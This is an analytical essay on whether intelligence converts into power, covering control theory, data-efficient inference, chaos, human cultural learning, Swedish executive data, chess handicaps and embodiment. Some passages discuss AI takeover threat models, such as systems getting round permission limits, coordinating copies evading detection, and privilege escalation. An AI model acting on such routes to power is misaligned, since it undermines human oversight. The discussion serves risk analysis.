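A model helps a system control things partly by letting it interpret what it observes. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much a controller can gain by observing. They measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A vent equally likely to be open or shut has one bit of entropy, and a vent known to be shut has none.

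Suppose the only control is a button that reverses the vent's position. A program that can't see the vent gains nothing by pressing it, because the vent is still equally likely to be open or shut. With a sensor, which supplies one bit of information, the program can press the button only when the vent is open and so be certain that it ends up shut. Touchette and Lloyd proved a general limit:

reduction in uncertainty with sensing ≤ greatest possible reduction without sensing + information gathered

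So each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed blind. If the button simply shut the vent, the program would need no sensor. *Steering as Dual to Learning*, a short post on LessWrong, describes learning as gathering information about the world and steering as using it up. The post claims that steering is impossible without learning, but a reply points out that some control needs no observation.

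The inequality gives only an upper limit, because a program may ignore its sensor or misuse it. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. Tomatoes will die in a greenhouse that is always at exactly 45 degrees, even though there is very little uncertainty about its temperature.

The bit measure from *Measuring Optimization Power* has no similar limit, because one observed bit can add far more than one bit of optimisation. For example, a control panel might have 20 vents and a switch that points left or right. Each direction is equally likely to be correct, and the panel accepts a vent setting only if the switch points the correct way. Otherwise all the vents stay shut, which is the worst outcome.

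There are 1,048,576 possible settings, so the best scores 20 bits. A program that guesses which way to turn the switch gets the best setting half the time and the worst the other half, averaging 10 bits. If it can read a label marked "left", it scores 20 bits every time. One bit of observation therefore adds 10 bits of optimisation on average, and would add 1,000 with 2,000 vents.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. The label removes one bit of uncertainty about the vents, which would otherwise be equally likely to end up in either of two settings, and leaves none. Yudkowsky noted that his measure calculates "the entropy of something", but it also measures how rare the good setting is among all the settings.

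Similarly, someone who learns a short password can gain control of a bank account, though only because the bank has already linked the account to that password. Restricting an AI system to very little incoming information would therefore not guarantee that it had little influence. But the panel example also depends on somebody having built the panel and on the program already knowing how to use it.

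### Inference from very little data

A system that could infer a great deal from a few observations would need less access to the world to build a model of it. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about six weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. After years of analysis, the two main theories are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to simple rules. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits favour the five-dimensional theory. People eventually work out much of the senders' physics and psychology, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines.

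Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He claims that an ideally rational superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might consider Newton's theory more likely. One bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but 20 well-chosen bits could single out one theory among a million. The amount of data isn't the obstacle, since a single webcam image can contain millions of bits.

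Yudkowsky also states that repeated data adds nothing new and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. These are the limits that matter in a 2023 reply by titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist. The physicist takes the passage to mean that the superintelligence could deduce the theories, in the sense of finding them reasonably probable, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky literally made.

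titotal accepts that the first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including that there are solid objects in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, because the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple shows little that the earlier ones didn't. The frames also fail to distinguish between explanations. A steady downward acceleration could mean that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls equally on everything. Newton's explanation requires an enormous mass outside the picture, and nothing in the picture suggests one.

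Two apples falling side by side seem to count against Newton's theory of gravity, because they do not visibly approach each other. The gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them less than the width of an atom in the first second. An observer would need measurements at different distances to check how gravity varies, and the webcam isn't precise enough. The pictures might not even show a real world. titotal illustrated the article with an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without using either theory of gravity.

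Yudkowsky's literal claim may still be true, but it is of little use to a planner. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, the kind of prediction that AIXI uses. A reasoner that starts with every computable hypothesis has general relativity among them before it sees any apple. But steering events depends on how probable the theory becomes. If general relativity's shortest description were 50 bits longer than that of Newton's theory, it would start out about a quadrillion times less likely, and images that fit both theories equally well would leave that ratio unchanged.

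The story makes a similar point. Its brilliant scientists think for years without being able to choose between their two theories, and then a few more bits of the right kind nearly settle the question at once. But they still extract far more from the first grid than most readers would expect, so the story remains a good warning against assuming that an AI system will need as much data as a human would.

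An early attempt to find real evidence for the claim failed. Commenters on *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* considered a machine-discovery program. One objected that its makers had told it to look for conserved quantities and had picked a situation because that advice would work there. Another, apparently Yudkowsky, called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

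titotal acknowledges that no real AI system would be limited to a few frames. A language model that has read physics textbooks has the benefit of centuries of other people's observations, so it has no need to rediscover gravity from an apple. The objection has more force for facts that nobody has yet observed, which may require laboratory experiments.

### Chaos

Chaotic systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows their laws perfectly, because small differences grow exponentially. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops any whole part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. Someone who has measured the starting number to 20 binary digits has used them all after 20 steps and can then only guess, however intelligent they are. A measurement a million times more precise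 adds about 20 digits, which extends the forecast by only 20 steps.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the same problem in the early 1960s, when he restarted a simple weather simulation from rounded figures and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. If errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, an error of 0.1 degrees grows to 3.2 degrees in ten days. Making the first measurement a hundred times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 13 days, and probably fewer in the real atmosphere, where very small errors grow faster. Averages can still be predictable. Nobody can predict the temperature in London at noon on a particular day next July, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

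Chaos is less of an obstacle to steering than to long-range forecasting, because a controller can keep measuring and correcting. In the doubling example, each step adds one bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's limit implies that a controller that can only nudge the number up or down must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. That is a modest requirement, and the nudges can be small if they come early enough. Similarly, a greenhouse program doesn't need to know the weather three weeks ahead if it can check a thermometer every minute. A plan that relies on predicting a long chain of chaotic events will fail however intelligent the planner is, but a plan that allows for corrections may work as long as the planner can observe what is happening and act on it.

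## Whether intelligence brings power

Step 4 of the argument about AI risk is that greater general ability brings greater influence over events. Supporters usually point to the human species, which has far more influence than any other animal. Sceptics note that, among individual people, the cleverest rarely hold positions of power.

### The human species

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for MIRI argues against some common remarks about the limits of intelligence. He answers the remark that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that humans needed intelligence to invent guns. He answers the question of where an AI system would get money by pointing out that the first humans had none either. Humans invented money, he says, and it exists for them and not for mice because they continue to believe in it. He concludes that humans used one ability, intelligence, to cure smallpox, build aeroplanes,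 cultivate wheat and tame fire.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats guns and money as alternatives to intelligence. But no single human did all of these things, and money works only when many people accept it. Human brains have also changed little over the tens of thousands of years in which people went from stone tools to spacecraft, so better brains can't explain that change, but accumulated culture can. Accumulated culture means the techniques, tools and institutions that each generation learns from the one before and adds to.

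### Children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two explanations of what makes human minds different. If humans have more general intelligence than other apes, children too young for school should do better than those apes on every kind of problem. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from each other, these children should do better on social problems but equally well on physical ones.

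The study tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average and the orangutans 6. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, spread over several days, with the same human experimenter throughout. Ten tasks concerned space, quantities and physical causes. The other six concerned communication, learning by watching, and working out what somebody else sees or wants. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

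| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Tracking a reward that changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
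| Gesturing towards a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural explanation and none for the general one, but the detailed results are less clear. The copying task had only three trials but makes up a third of the social average, and without it the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to about 20. The tie on physical tasks is largely due to the stick task, which each child or ape tried once. On the other three tasks about physical causes, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, of which other people's intentions are one. That would be much closer to the general ability Yudkowsky has in mind.

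Other researchers have since given the same tests to more species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. These animals may all be equally clever, or the tests may be poor at detecting differences in general ability. In the second case, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that their general ability is equal.

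The children were also two and a half years old, so the study shows where human minds start. An adult who has been to school is far better at arithmetic than any chimpanzee, but all such adults grew up within a culture, and testing them would not separate the effects of their brains from those of teaching.

### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses these results in *The Secret of Our Success* to argue that accumulated know-how made humans dominant. According to Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), Henrich also draws on the fate of lost European explorers. They had ordinary human brains but often starved where local people lived well, because they did not know how to find or prepare the food.

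Clarke and Heyes, in a review essay on Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, describe how successive generations can improve a product until it is better than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime through trial and error or creative insight. The people involved need not be especially smart. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, mentions contests that chimpanzees often win against humans. One is matching pennies, in which two players each secretly pick one of two options. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Chimpanzees settle on the mathematically best mix of choices faster than humans do.

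In slides for a talk, Henrich (2016) also presents a comparison of ten island societies in Oceania. Larger islands had larger populations, which had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. These differences arose within a few thousand years, so differences in inborn intelligence are an unlikely cause. But the sample is small, and larger islands may also have better materials or a greater variety of things to catch.

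A toy model shows how population size could matter. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of inventing a useful technique, and each generation forgets a tenth of the techniques that the last one knew. An island of 1,000 people gains ten techniques per generation. Its stock grows until it reaches 100, when the island forgets as many techniques per generation as it gains. An island of 10,000 people with the same brains ends up with 1,000 techniques.

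In the same model, doubling everyone's chance of inventing something doubles the final stock, and so does halving the rate of forgetting. The effects of population, memory and individual ability multiply. Henrich's evidence is therefore compatible with individual intelligence mattering a great deal, as long as a group preserves what individuals discover.

### A machine that has read everything

If humans became dominant through individual reasoning, a machine that reasons better might do the same, and faster. But if accumulated culture was the cause, a very intelligent machine that knew nothing would be about as helpless as a stranded explorer.

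But nobody is building a machine like that. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The children in Herrmann's study stood out for their ability to learn what others already knew, and language models do this on an enormous scale. Copying a trained model also loses nothing, so a population of copies could have a forgetting rate close to zero. The cultural explanation therefore weakens the analogy between a clever machine and a clever species, but it also gives a new reason to expect such machines to be capable.

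Reading would not give a machine everything that culture gives people. Many practical skills never get written down, and much of culture consists of arrangements between people, such as the ownership of a company, which a machine would not gain by learning company law. Humans can also read the same texts, so the machine's advantage lies in knowing more of them at once and in combining parts that no single expert has read.

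### The most intelligent person who ever lived

People in the same society share much of the same culture, yet some have vastly more power than others. Against this background, Hanson asked in 2008 what separates Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence from wealth and power. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, for example by buying a phone that smart engineers designed. This explains how money can substitute for ability, but it also strengthens Hanson's point, because the buyer gets the outcome without having the engineers' ability.

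The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the question again in May 2026 in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). He describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that, by his definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

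The example of Stalin is a problem for the definition as people use it in conversation, but not for Legg and Hutter's formula, which counts the Soviet state as part of his environment. To score well, his way of choosing actions would have to succeed from a vast range of starting positions, and in very few of them would he control a secret police. He did rise from a poor family, which suggests considerable ability of some kind. But many other revolutionaries started out in similar positions, and we can't tell from one career how much was skill and how much was luck.

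Patel then considers a narrower definition, on which intelligence means skill with abstract concepts. But the most powerful people don't have the most of this skill. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he suspects that extreme power may be less related to this kind of intelligence than to height. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate.

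### Swedish test scores

Sweden has unusually good evidence on this question because its army tested nearly all men at about age 18 while military service was compulsory. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and rated him on qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

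In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the records of 1.3 million Swedish men to their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company, with assets of at least $1.3 billion, had done better than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test and 92 per cent in the interview, and was taller than 74 per cent. In predicting who would become a chief executive, the interview rating carried 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. Patel's guess about height is therefore wrong for Swedish chief executives, although running a company is very different from running a superpower.

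The study also shows that a high score guarantees little. Men from the top 4 per cent on the cognitive test made up 17 per cent of the heads of large companies, about four times their share of the population. But more than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median head of a large company. For every head of a large company in the country, more than 100 of these men worked in lower management.

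Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still earned 9.7 times as much after adjusting for all three traits. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability alone, because nearly a third of these executives scored in the range of the lowest three-quarters of men.

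Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses Swedish records on all municipal politicians and national legislators, and describes the system as an "inclusive meritocracy". In a 2016 draft, Dal Bó and colleagues found that municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the population.

The evidence on top earners is more contested. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 men who had taken the army's test. Their abstract reports a strong relationship between ability and wages overall. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability stops rising, at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about 84 per cent of people. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below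 them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between top occupations, such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament, were unrelated to cognitive ability.

*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* disputes the plateau. It finds that, near the top, average earnings rise more steeply with ability, and average ability rises more steeply with earnings. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also points out that Keuschnigg and colleagues studied only cognitive skills, and only among men in Sweden.

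Even if the plateau is real, it doesn't show that intelligence stops being useful. In a country where income depends on ability but a few people also win an enormous lottery, the richest people would be lottery winners of average intelligence, yet a cleverer person would still earn more in any ordinary job. The ability of the most powerful people is evidence about how people reach the very top, but the argument about AI risk depends on how much power additional ability brings.

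### Capability and power

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used evidence about the cognitive ability of leaders in an argument against AI takeover. They expect AI systems to be far better than people at tasks with short horizons and clear feedback. Over longer periods, they argue, the world is so unpredictable that extra reasoning power brings diminishing returns, which would explain why leaders need to be clever but not exceptionally so. People could therefore compete with an AI system that has long-term plans by using AI systems for short tasks.

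The Swedish data fit this account fairly well, but two parts of it are open to question. A planner can often correct its course as it goes instead of forecasting far ahead, as with chaotic systems, so unpredictability may protect people less than Barak and Edelman suppose. Their defence also requires the AI systems that do short tasks to keep acting in their users' interests.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. They observe that modern humans differ little biologically from ancient ones and can do more mostly because of knowledge and technology. They conclude that people can let AI systems become more capable while limiting their power, for example by controlling what a system may do without permission.

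The phrase "powerful AI" conflates how capable a system is with how much power it has. Because these are distinct, people could intervene by limiting the power of a capable system. Those limits might not hold, since the system could use its capability to get round them and its owners could make money by relaxing them.

The LessWrong post *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* similarly separates an agent's intelligence from its competence. Someone who loses their legs can achieve fewer goals in many environments, but it would be odd to call them less intelligent. The post therefore treats Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition as a description of "general competence", which depends on sensors, limbs, processing speed and memory as well as on intelligence. In the extreme case, an agent with direct control over every part of its environment could set everything to the state it wanted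 without perceiving any of it.

The point about legs applies to the one-sentence definition but not to the formula, in which losing legs changes the agent's environment but not its score.

The post's more useful suggestion is to vary one factor at a time, for example by asking how much better an agent would do in a given environment if its intelligence increased and everything else stayed the same. This would make step 4 testable, at least in small settings. The approach also shows why a large company is a poor model of a superintelligent machine. A company outperforms its employees partly because it has thousands of hands and eyes, which a machine would not gain by becoming more intelligent.

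The post then uses "intelligence" only for the process that creates and updates an agent's understanding, which is close to Chollet's definition. One commenter correctly objected that people ordinarily use the word for any cognitive ability.

### Inherited resources

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that intelligence concerns how well an agent uses its resources. Suppose one person inherits $1 million and turns it into $1.1 million, while another turns $1,000 into $100,000 in the same time. The second person has used her money much better, though she is still much poorer. On this view, an army that comes with the office of president doesn't count towards the president's intelligence.

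The reply saves the definition but makes step 4 harder to defend, because the second grower still has less than a tenth of the first grower's money.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another LessWrong post, describes much of human power as "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move large sums because banks respond to the right signature or password, and a rightful king in a fantasy story rules because his world contains a test that only he can pass. The post describes intelligence, by contrast, as the ability to gain privileges that nobody meant to grant, as a hacker does.

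According to the post, it would be a mistake to conclude that intelligence determines how fast power grows, because gaining assets is much easier for those who already have some. To a first approximation, power grows in proportion to existing power, so a head start can last a long time. If $1,000 grows by 30 per cent a year and $1 million grows by 5 per cent, the smaller fortune needs about 32 years to catch up. Even if the smaller fortune doubles every year, it needs almost 11 years, and the owner of the larger one may notice and respond.

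The post suggests that a superintelligence could find a shortcut past this slow growth, and gives a speculative example in which one invents nanotechnology and takes over the planet's surface. But it reports no known case of an individual making such a drastic and rapid jump since humans began to allocate resources through privileges. Chimpanzees are an imperfect precedent for what could happen to humans, because they had no such system for early humans to get past.

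The post also suggests that world leaders may underestimate what a vastly superhuman mind could do without keyholder power, because they know from their own careers how much that power counts. People who worry about AI, it suggests, are often outsiders who taught themselves, and may overestimate how far anyone can get by being clever.

### The narrow range of human ability

One reader answered Patel by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably couldn't, which suggests that intelligence contributes a good deal to power even though the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Other sources of power vary so much between people that they obscure the effect of intelligence.

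Even if ability increases influence, the two can be weakly correlated when people differ little in ability. Suppose a person's influence is the sum of two independent numbers, one for ability and one for everything else, such as family, luck and office. If ability varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and everything else with a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between ability and influence is 1 ÷ √(1² + 3²), or about 0.32. If ability varied with a standard deviation of 10 instead, the correlation would be about 0.96, although each unit of ability would still add exactly one unit of influence.

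A modest correlation between intelligence and influence among people is therefore compatible with a very large effect for a machine far outside the human range. A system 20 units above the human average in ability, and average in everything else, would have more influence than almost anyone.

The calculation rests on two assumptions that may be false. One is that ability keeps adding the same amount of influence beyond the human range. This fails in noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. The other is that the machine is average in everything else. A new AI system has no family, citizenship, reputation or legal right to own anything, so it might start well below any human on the second number. We can't settle either question from the studies of executives and politicians, because everybody in them had a human level of ability and a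 human place in society.

### Copies that work together

Patel accepts that intelligence brings power to groups. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. He attributes this to people in smarter societies saving and cooperating more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel expects AI to bring power in much the same way, through automated firms.

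The correlation between nations is weak evidence about causes, because richer countries can afford better schools and health care, which raise test scores. The example of Trevithick is more persuasive. Patel's readers replied that Trevithick needed other people to build and finance his engines, and they kept most of the benefit, whereas an AI system could work with copies of itself.

A commenter on Patel's post at the Effective Altruism Forum adds that human groups have to combine people with different talents, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. A physicist may be bad at politics, and a politician may not know what physics makes possible. A single AI model could understand both, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue shared goals in ways that people would struggle to detect or prevent.

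In the toy model of island societies, copies of an AI system would be a large population with high individual ability and very little forgetting. This comparison overstates their advantage, because the copies are likely to share many of the same ideas and make the same mistakes, whereas ten thousand people with different experiences will have different ideas. The copies also need computers, which somebody has to pay for.

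Having the same goal doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two copies each want to be the one in charge, they conflict because they are identical. But copies that share goals that don't refer to themselves avoid much of the bargaining and mistrust that limit human groups. This seems the best reason to doubt that the careers of individual people are a good guide to what an AI system could achieve.

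### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, people can measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. The stronger player starts with fewer and fewer pieces until each side wins about equally often. Yudkowsky and Soares use this idea in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the supplement to their book. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would probably beat anyone below the level of a chess master even if he started without one of his rooks. They say one way to understand the claim that Carlsen is smarter at chess is that he can win with fewer resources.

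Computers can give larger handicaps. Developers have trained versions of the program Leela Chess Zero to start without a knight or even a queen. In fast games, the version without a queen beats many experienced amateurs, and the version without a knight can beat grandmasters. Both do worse when their opponents have more time to think.

By the usual rule of thumb, a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. A full set of pieces, excluding the king, is worth 39 pawns. Giving up a knight removes about 8 per cent of a player's material, a rook 13 per cent and a queen 23 per cent. Leela's wins without a queen are extraordinary by human standards, but it still starts those games with more than three-quarters of its opponent's material. With only a king it could never win, however skilled it was, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

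How much missing material a player's skill can make up for also depends on the opponent. A program without its queen can win only if the other player makes mistakes, and a perfect opponent would not make any. Even an imperfect opponent can simplify the game by trading pieces. If the sides start with 39 and 30 points and each loses 20 points in trades, they are left with 19 and 10, and the ratio between them rises from 1.3 to almost 2. The program also has fewer pieces left for setting traps.

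Yudkowsky and Soares add that a big enough gap in skill makes a player "instrumentally efficient" relative to someone else, meaning that the other person can't predict any of the player's mistakes. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, most people should doubt their own judgement, and so should anyone who thinks they have spotted an obvious flaw in a superintelligence's plan. But an instrumentally efficient player can't win from every position. If Leela had only a king left, it would get at best a draw, even if it played flawlessly.

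The real world differs from chess in ways that help both the poorer and the richer side. Someone with little money can trade, borrow and recruit, whereas a chess player can't buy extra pieces or persuade the opponent's to change sides. But the richer side in a real conflict isn't held to equal turns and fixed rules as a chess player is, and can refuse to play, change the rules or switch off the opponent's computer. Chess shows that skill can replace material, but how much it can replace in a real conflict would have to be worked out from that conflict.

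Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that when two intelligences of the same level compete, the wealthier one usually wins. He also noted that even superior technology needs material resources, since a nuclear bomb small enough for a suitcase still takes a few kilograms of matter. An advanced AI system may face rivals of similar ability. If several companies had such systems, money, computers and legal authority would probably determine which one prevailed. To gain power, a system that started with none of these would have to be much more intelligent than the other systems as well as people.

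## Whether intelligence needs a body to develop

Some philosophers and roboticists doubt that a machine without a body can become intelligent, which it would have to do before it could use intelligence to make up for missing money or staff. Some think intelligence consists partly in a body's interaction with the world. Others think a mind has to learn through a body, even if it could later do without one. Both views imply that a system trained mainly on text and images will fail at certain tasks, so we can check the views against what recent AI systems do.

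### Skilled coping

*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes how an adult learns to drive. A novice follows rules that anyone could apply, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens for an engine that is racing or straining, sounds that no instructor can fully put into words. A competent driver notices far too much and has to choose a plan that lets them ignore most of it. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator, while an expert slows down in the right way without having to decide.

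Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus thinks that experience changes how the bend looks to the driver, and the sight of it then prompts the right response. He concludes that the expert has not stored a better set of rules. His intellectual example is chess. Excellent players can play nearly as well as usual with only five to ten seconds a move, which leaves almost no time to compare alternatives.

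Dreyfus's main target was early AI research, in which programmers tried to write down what people know. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) argues that the hard part was knowing which facts matter, not storing millions of them. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested giving a program descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the relevant facts listed. But the program would need another description to recognise that it was at a party, and so on without end. This is a version of what philosophers call the frame problem. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. Occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, and people can see why such facts matter when they come across them.

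Dreyfus had more hope for neural networks, because they learn by adjusting connections instead of storing facts. But any two things are alike in countless ways, and a network can't learn human skills unless it picks out the same similarities as humans. He thought people pick out the same ones because they have similar bodies and needs and a common culture. A machine would therefore need a model of a body "very much like ours", with its pains, pleasures and ways of moving, and he thought such a project had no chance of success.

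If Dreyfus was right, a system without that model should be unable to tell what matters in an unrestricted situation. This prediction has failed for situations described in words. A language model can explain why goldenrod beside the track might affect a bet, though no programmer listed goldenrod as relevant. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not be enough, but he overlooked how much people reveal in writing about what they find similar and important. A network can learn from that writing without having a body like the writers' own. His account of driving has held up better, since experts write down few of the fine distinctions they make.

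### Robots without maps

Brooks shared Dreyfus's view that bodies matter, and he built robots to show how. Earlier robots had separate modules for perceiving, planning and acting, which passed descriptions of the world to each other. Brooks instead connected many simple activities directly to a robot's sensors and motors (*Intelligence Without Representation*, 1991).

In a greenhouse, for example, one activity could turn the robot away from nearby objects and another could keep it wandering. A third could override the wandering whenever a sensor found dry soil. The robot would have no map to update if the grower moved a bench overnight. Brooks's own robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) made situatedness and embodiment the two cornerstones of this approach. He did accept partial models of the world, according to a quotation in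 *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review with the same title as one of his papers.

Dreyfus thought the robots were an advance but compared them to ants, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, objected instead that an operating system or a database is also a real environment in which an agent can act, and that experiments there cost much less than experiments with robots. On this view, starting with robots is neither necessary for AI research nor a guarantee of success.

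Brooks also held that higher intellect had to be built on perception and movement, so researchers should begin with the abilities of simple animals and work upwards. AI has not developed in that order. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture while robots still had trouble with ordinary housework. AI therefore didn't need animal skills before it could reason abstractly, although robots may still need something like Brooks's approach to acquire those skills.

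### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that nobody can say how well software will perform without knowing what interprets it. Suppose a greenhouse program sends a 1 to open the vents and a 0 to shut them. If an electrician swaps the wires, the same program will shut the vents on hot days and kill the tomatoes. Bennett would describe the result as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it succeeds or fails.

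Bennett calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism". Descartes thought that an immaterial mind acted on the body through the pineal gland, and Bennett thinks AI researchers give the computer the same role. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that an agent's universal intelligence depends on the reference machine.

The charge is correct but has limited consequences. The grower can keep the wiring fixed and test which of two programs works better with it. A program that checks the thermometer could also discover the swapped wires and reverse its own signals. But a score still reflects the whole arrangement, not only the program. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different results on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses.

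Bennett's alternative treats the mind, the body and their surroundings as one system. The physical machine determines a "vocabulary", the set of facts about the world that the system can register or bring about. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to learn, from few examples, a rule that also works in new cases. Among the rules that fit the examples, Bennett recommends the "weakest", the one compatible with the most possibilities. Suppose the grower's records show that opening the vents was right at 26, 28 and 30 degrees. A rule covering only those three temperatures fits the records, and so does one covering everything above 25. The second is weaker in Bennett's sense and more likely to be useful in new cases. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak rules improved the rate of successful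 generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing simple ones.

Bennett concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed, because the ideal vocabulary would include every fact about the environment and no finite machine could use it. But this limit applies to people too, and Bennett does not show how far above human ability it lies. A machine could fall well short of the theoretical maximum and still outperform every human, so the conclusion about safety does not follow.

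Rejecting dualism doesn't require giving AI a robot body either. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) also finds traces of dualism in research on intelligence, but proposes that intelligence is a certain kind of computation, which removes the sharp distinction between brain and body.

Bennett's prediction in the 2025 paper is easier to test. He writes that models like GPT-4, which depend on sheer scale, struggle with novelty "and always will", because novel things are those with few examples. Astra's near-perfect score on games designed to be unfamiliar is strong evidence against this prediction if it applies to AI in general. Bennett could reply that he meant only pure approximation, since he counts OpenAI's o3, which reasons in steps before it answers, as a hybrid. The prediction would then cover only a kind of system that leading developers no longer rely on.

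### Words and things

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can mean anything to the system that uses them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it in 1990 with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who would go from one meaningless string of symbols to another. In Bennett's version, "cat" is just a sound until someone interprets it. Harnad thought a system had to connect at least some words to things through its senses.

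In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao applies a similar idea to models such as GPT-3. He says the contents of the internet are not about anything in the way an infant's visual field is about the world. A model trained on them might pick up a sense of time from the order of its data, but it would have no sense of space, distance or relative arrangement.

The claim about space was wrong. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model that had learned only from text. A rough map can help a model predict text, because neighbouring towns share roads, weather and local news, so their names appear in similar sentences.

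A system can have a rough map of the world's cities without being able to point at one. Models that learn from images as well as text can connect many words to things in a photograph, which deals with much of the practical problem. Harnad's deeper question was whether the symbols mean anything to the system itself or only to its users, and no test score can settle that.

### Learning by doing

Another reason to give a learner a body is that it can then intervene. As the greenhouse records showed, a program that only watches can mistake an effect for a cause. It could correct the mistake if it were able to move a vent itself.

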